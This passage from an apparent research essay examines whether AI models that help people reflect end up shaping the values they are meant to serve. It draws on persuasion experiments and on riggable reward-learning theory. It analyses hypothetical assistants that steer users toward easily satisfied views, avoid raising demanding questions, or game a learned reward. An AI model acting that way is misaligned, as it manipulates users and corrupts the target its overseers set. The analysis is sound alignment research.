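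The next stage gave the AI more influence. GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers combined these votes into a "moral graph" that developers could use to train AI systems. But they had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Having GPT-4 write an equally good story for the reverse change would help measure this effect. If people approved of a move from obedience to independence and also of the reverse, their votes would reflect the storytelling.

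Klingefjord and colleagues compared their method with pol.is, an online platform where people write statements and vote on those of others. Participants rated the new method higher on questions such as whether they trusted the process, but these ratings don't show whether the cards were accurate. To test that, researchers could interview people twice, a few weeks apart. Some would have a different interviewer each time, either two chatbots with different instructions or a chatbot and a human. Others would have the same interviewer both times, to show how much cards vary anyway. If the cards differed much more when the interviewer changed, the interviewer would be supplying part of what they contain.

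Even then, the person might be right to keep the card. Someone with only a vague sense of what matters to them may need another person's questions to turn it into a definite view. Researchers could ask them to write down their values before the interview and, a month later, to choose between that account and the card without knowing which was which. The choice would give some idea of whether they still endorsed the chatbot's version.

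## What the findings imply for assistants that take part in reflection

Values cards from chatbot interviews could guide the training of AI systems. That would be one form of the proposal that an AI should serve the values a person would reach on reflection and also help the person reflect.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the best-known account of such a target. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would give him what he asked for but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should treat humanity as a good friend would treat Fred, by acting on what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, as far as those wishes agree.

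Yudkowsky uses "distance" for the gap between a person's present view and their extrapolated one. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the new view once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Most of the persuasion experiments involved conversations of less than 15 minutes, so they provide little evidence about how far an assistant could influence someone over years of teaching.

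The experiments bear most directly on proposals in which people actually reflect with an assistant. In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI predicts the reflection from a model of the person's mind, so nobody has to talk to it. But that AI must still decide what the imagined person learns, and from whom. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each consistent by its own standards.

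Some philosophers hold that what a person should value is whatever an idealised version of them would value. If so, what they should value depends heavily on how the idealising is done, and there is no independent answer to check the result against. Someone who works as a nurse for ten years before reading any political philosophy might settle on different values than if they had read it first. Asking the person which path was better would not settle the question, because each version of them would probably approve of the path that produced it. An assistant that suggests what to read or think about next chooses part of that path.

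### The argument, premise by premise

The experiments bear on an argument against treating a person's conclusions as the assistant's target:

1. The assistant's target is whatever the person concludes after reflecting with it.
2. The assistant's conduct changes that conclusion.
3. Some of the change follows the assistant's leaning and not the merits of the views.
4. The assistant therefore partly sets its own target.

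Developers decide what target an assistant has, so we don't need an experiment to establish the first premise. They could make it false by fixing the target before any reflection, but this has a drawback. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers train it on a user's initial preferences. If the user at first approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

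#### Does the assistant change the conclusion?

There is strong evidence that an assistant's behavior changes the answers people give soon afterwards. The first autocomplete experiment raised the share of participants who said social media is good for society from 35% to 45%, and chatbots that argued openly have had large effects on people's policy views.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to assisted reflection. Its 83 participants talked through a social issue with a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. The chatbot opposed whatever the participant argued, supported it, or stayed balanced. Opinions changed for 59% of people with the opposing chatbot, compared with 33% with the supportive one and 31% with the balanced one. These figures are rough because the groups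 averaged fewer than 30 people, but they suggest that an assistant's conduct can still affect a user's opinions after the user has talked to someone else.

The evidence about considered views is weaker. Most of the shift in policy views fades within months. Eight weeks of hidden arguments had almost no effect, but those users had not asked for help thinking about the subject.

Every conversation partner influences people, and this is not in itself a defect. Yudkowsky explicitly rejects extrapolating what someone would decide "alone in a padded cell", partly because contact with others can make people kinder. But an assistant may go on to manage a person's affairs according to a value it persuaded them to adopt, which a friend does not usually do. Friends also hold different views from one another, whereas a single assistant may discuss the same question with millions of people and move them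 all towards the same view. In typed conversations, it may also be more persuasive than any friend, since the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested outperformed even elite debaters.

#### Does the change follow the leaning or the merits?

When people disagree about the merits of a view, it is hard to show that a change of mind did not follow them. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this difficulty by giving participants a choice with a right answer. Each participant set up a virtual savings plan and chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage of the savings at the end. The final value was

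(payment per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

One fund must be better for a given contribution, though few people would see which at a glance. Suppose someone pays in 100 each period. In this made-up example, fund A charges 1 per purchase and 10% at the end, while fund B charges 5 per purchase and 5% at the end. Before growth, A gives 99 × 0.90 = 89.1 and B gives 95 × 0.95 = 90.25. Growth multiplies both by the same amount, so B is better whatever the market does. For someone who pays in only 50, A is better, at 44.1 compared with 42.75.

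The researchers randomly chose which fund a chatbot would promote. The share of participants choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than with no advice when the chatbot promoted that fund, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers who earned a commission also influenced the choice, but less. A chatbot that the researchers presented as the bank's own moved people 9.9 points further than the human advisers did towards the better fund, and 13.6 points further towards the worse one.

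Some of AI's influence comes from giving people good reasons, which ought to change minds. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. Some participants in the fund experiment may likewise have chosen the better fund because of a sound calculation. But the chatbot was about as effective at promoting the worse fund, which no sound calculation supported. People evidently could not tell the good case from the bad one, so their conclusions depended heavily on which side the chatbot took.

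This is the best evidence that some changes follow an assistant's leaning, but it concerns an unfamiliar sum. The evidence about values is thinner. People followed ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma as readily without an argument as with one, which the merits of the argument can't easily explain. Frantzi and colleagues also found that a model moved people's views on feminism in opposite directions when it took opposite positions. In both cases, the researchers measured judgements on a single question soon after the influence.

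#### Is there an uninfluenced view to protect?

A critic could reply that the assistant has nothing to distort, because nobody has an uninfluenced view. People take their values from parents, teachers and chance meetings, and they would be attached to different customs if they had grown up in another country.

This may well be true, but the argument requires only a comparison between assistants. If randomly assigned groups reflect with assistants that lean in opposite directions and reach different conclusions, the leaning must have caused the difference, whatever the participants would have concluded alone. Opinions are also stable enough for such a comparison to be meaningful. In the control group of the feminism experiment, ratings before and afterwards correlated at 0.94.

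The critic has a point about merits. With the funds, we can calculate which conclusion is better. But if a person's values are just whatever they would conclude after ideal reflection, nobody can first identify the right values and then check whether the assistant led the person towards them. A difference between the two groups would show that the assistants had influenced the conclusion, but not which group, if either, had reflected well.

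### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a mathematical account of the same problem. They consider an agent that learns its reward function, the rule that scores its results, while it is already trying to score well. The learning process assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, depending on everything the agent has done and observed. With two candidates, R_A and R_B,

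expected reward function = P(A) × R_A + P(B) × R_B

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the agent ends up with each. The process is riggable if the agent can change this expected result by choosing different actions. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the correct reward function, so that the agent's actions can only help it discover the answer. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable.

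Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who wonders whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer of whichever parent they ask. Banking is the easier way to earn a high reward. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

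A process can also be unriggable but open to influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is still one half, so the agent has not rigged the process. But it can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

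An assistant that can predict which arguments lead to which conclusion is much like the child who knows what each parent will say. The autocomplete experiment would be a riggable process if an AI took the survey answers as its target, because the choice of slant changed how many people gave each answer. The definition also applies at every stage of a conversation, so an assistant that has learned a user's opinion and can strengthen or weaken it can rig the outcome for that user, even if the average opinion across all users stays the same.

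Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make it uninfluenceable, people must rigorously decide in advance what counts as the right answer. This is a serious difficulty for assisted reflection, in which the person is supposed to be able to revise both their values and how they think about them.

They also simulated the child's choice with a simple learning agent on a small grid, where every step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent learned to ask neither. It remained half committed to each career and collected the banker's money, for an apparent reward of 4.9 and a reward of −0.1 by the correct standard. An assistant could do something similar by never raising a question that might lead the user to a more demanding view. Experiments that compare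 what people think before and after a conversation would miss this, because the conversation would never take place.

### When steering pays

An assistant may be able to rig a process without having any reason to do so. As a hypothetical example, suppose a person is choosing between views A and B, and A is easier to satisfy. The assistant can earn a reward of 1 if the person endorses A and 0.6 if they endorse B. The probability that the person endorses A is 0.35 with balanced help and 0.45 if the assistant steers.

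Balanced help: 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.74

Steering: 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.78

Steering raises the probability that a person chooses A by 0.10, and the reward is 0.4 higher when they do, so expected reward rises by 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04. Training that raises expected reward would therefore favour steering, even if no developer wanted people to choose A.

Now suppose that steering takes effort and lowers the reward by 0.03 whichever view the person ends up with. The expected reward is 0.78 − 0.03 = 0.75, still more than 0.74. But the assistant earns 0.97 instead of 1 by the standard of A, and 0.57 instead of 0.6 by the standard of B. Steering makes the result worse according to both views, which Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. It raises the expected reward only because it changes which view counts.

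If A and B earned the same reward, the assistant would have no incentive to steer toward either. It might still favor one side, as GPT-4o seems to have done in the feminism experiment without any instruction to do so, and this could distort reflection as much as deliberate steering would. But if A earned more reward, further training would tend to strengthen whatever conduct made A more likely.

It may be hard to keep an assistant from having a stake in what its users want. If training rewards it for satisfying them, it will get more reward from people whose wishes are easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks an AI to help her eat healthily. An AI that aims to maximise her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about health than to keep encouraging better habits. She would end up satisfied and approve of what it had done, although her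 earlier self would have been horrified.

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which side to take. The experiments are evidence that an assistant could steer people's views, but none shows an assistant doing so to make those views easier to satisfy. Whether an assistant would steer for that reason depends on how developers train it.

### Whose evaluation should count

Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematical model of an AI's decisions to cover people whose preferences change. In their model, how a person evaluates the AI's actions depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions. The AI influences someone if this state develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

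In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. His present self rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. If only his final evaluation counts, the score is positive after a single step. An assistant whose target is the conclusion a person finally reaches is closest to this last case, since it ignores any earlier objections.

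The ratings alone cannot show that the influence is bad. A teacher who makes a reluctant pupil sit through concerts until the pupil loves music could produce the same ratings. Most people would judge the two cases differently because of how the change came about and what it led to, which the ratings don't measure.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Holding a person's initial preferences fixed can trap them in views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition among the objectives that treat one evaluation as correct, so someone must first identify that evaluation. Even then, pursuing it can drive the person away from it. In their example, Derek wants most of all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it.

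The most cautious objective allows the AI to act, including by influencing the person, only if every view the person could come to hold would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case this rules out every action, and it would often do the same for people whose possible views conflict. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends who are changing in ways that both find acceptable, without any theory of whose preferences should count.

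### What the remedies can do

#### Accuracy and disclosure

Developers could require assistants to be accurate, which would at least rule out invented evidence. But true claims can still mislead, as they did in the conspiracy experiments. In the two-fund illustration, an assistant could truthfully say that fund A charges a fifth as much per purchase and still lead a person who pays in 100 each period to choose the worse fund.

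*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that reading a chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence, while a label identifying it as AI did not help. Showing the instructions reduced the chatbot's estimated influence by at least 2 points on each of the 60 policies. However, the experiment deliberately used policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier work, so the benefit may be smaller for a typical issue.

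In the fund experiment, telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not reduce its influence. Greubel and colleagues also cite research in which labelling products as sponsored did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's ability to sell them. Perhaps people can use a disclosure only if it specifies what to watch for, as the full instructions did. People may also find it harder to resist advice about a calculation they cannot do than advocacy for a policy they already have feelings about.

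If an assistant's leaning comes from its training, developers could measure it and tell users, for example, that people who discuss a certain issue with the assistant tend to move four points in one direction. This would be more specific than a general warning, but users would still have to work out how to correct for it.

#### Arguments from both sides

Presenting both sides addresses the main weakness of the persuasion experiments, in which people heard only one. It need not discourage people from changing their minds, since 31% of those who talked to Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot did. But the study did not test whether they had better reasons than people in the other groups.

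A balanced assistant also has to weigh options by the evidence. Giving equal weight to both funds would understate the case for the better one, and on moral questions someone still has to decide which positions and considerations to include. Arguing against whatever the user thinks doesn't solve this, because it pushes users away from their initial view whether or not that view was right. In Song and colleagues' experiment, it also tended to lower people's trust in the chatbot, which would give a company that wants satisfied users a reason to drop it.

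#### Several assistants

Consulting several assistants helps only if they differ. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tended to conform when several chatbots presented similar arguments, so assistants that share a leaning could do more harm together than one would alone. This matters in practice because the models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared all leaned the same way overall on survey questions.

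A better use of several assistants would be to test the process. Developers could randomly assign people to reflect with assistants that lean in known, opposite directions, and compare the conclusions. If the groups agree, the leaning probably had little effect. If they disagree, the AI should not yet treat either conclusion as its target. Similarly, Yudkowsky recommends that when an extrapolation gives unpredictable or contradictory results, an early version of the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing.

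This test would apply the definition of a riggable process almost directly. But it can only compare groups, because one person cannot reflect on a question twice from the same starting point, and it would not detect a consideration that both assistants left out.

#### A delay before a view counts

Requiring a view to last for several months before an AI acts on it would remove much of the effect of a single conversation. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If steering faded by the same proportion in the illustration with views A and B, it would raise the chance of A by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 10. The assistant would gain about 0.006 instead of 0.04, so steering would no longer be worthwhile if it also involved a loss of 0.03.

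The calculation assumes that the assistant doesn't influence the person during the delay. An assistant that talked to the person every evening could keep renewing the shift. A delay would also reward lasting influence more than influence that fades, and Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI trained to plan over longer periods can discover more ways to influence people. They conclude that neither short nor long planning periods reliably remove the incentive to do so.

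Waiting does not separate good changes from bad ones either. A delay would be more useful if it ended with a review in which the person sees their original reasons and the best arguments on each side, prepared by someone other than the assistant they had been using. Developers could instead judge changes against what the person would conclude by reflecting without the assistant, but this would lose whatever the assistant could have helped them understand.
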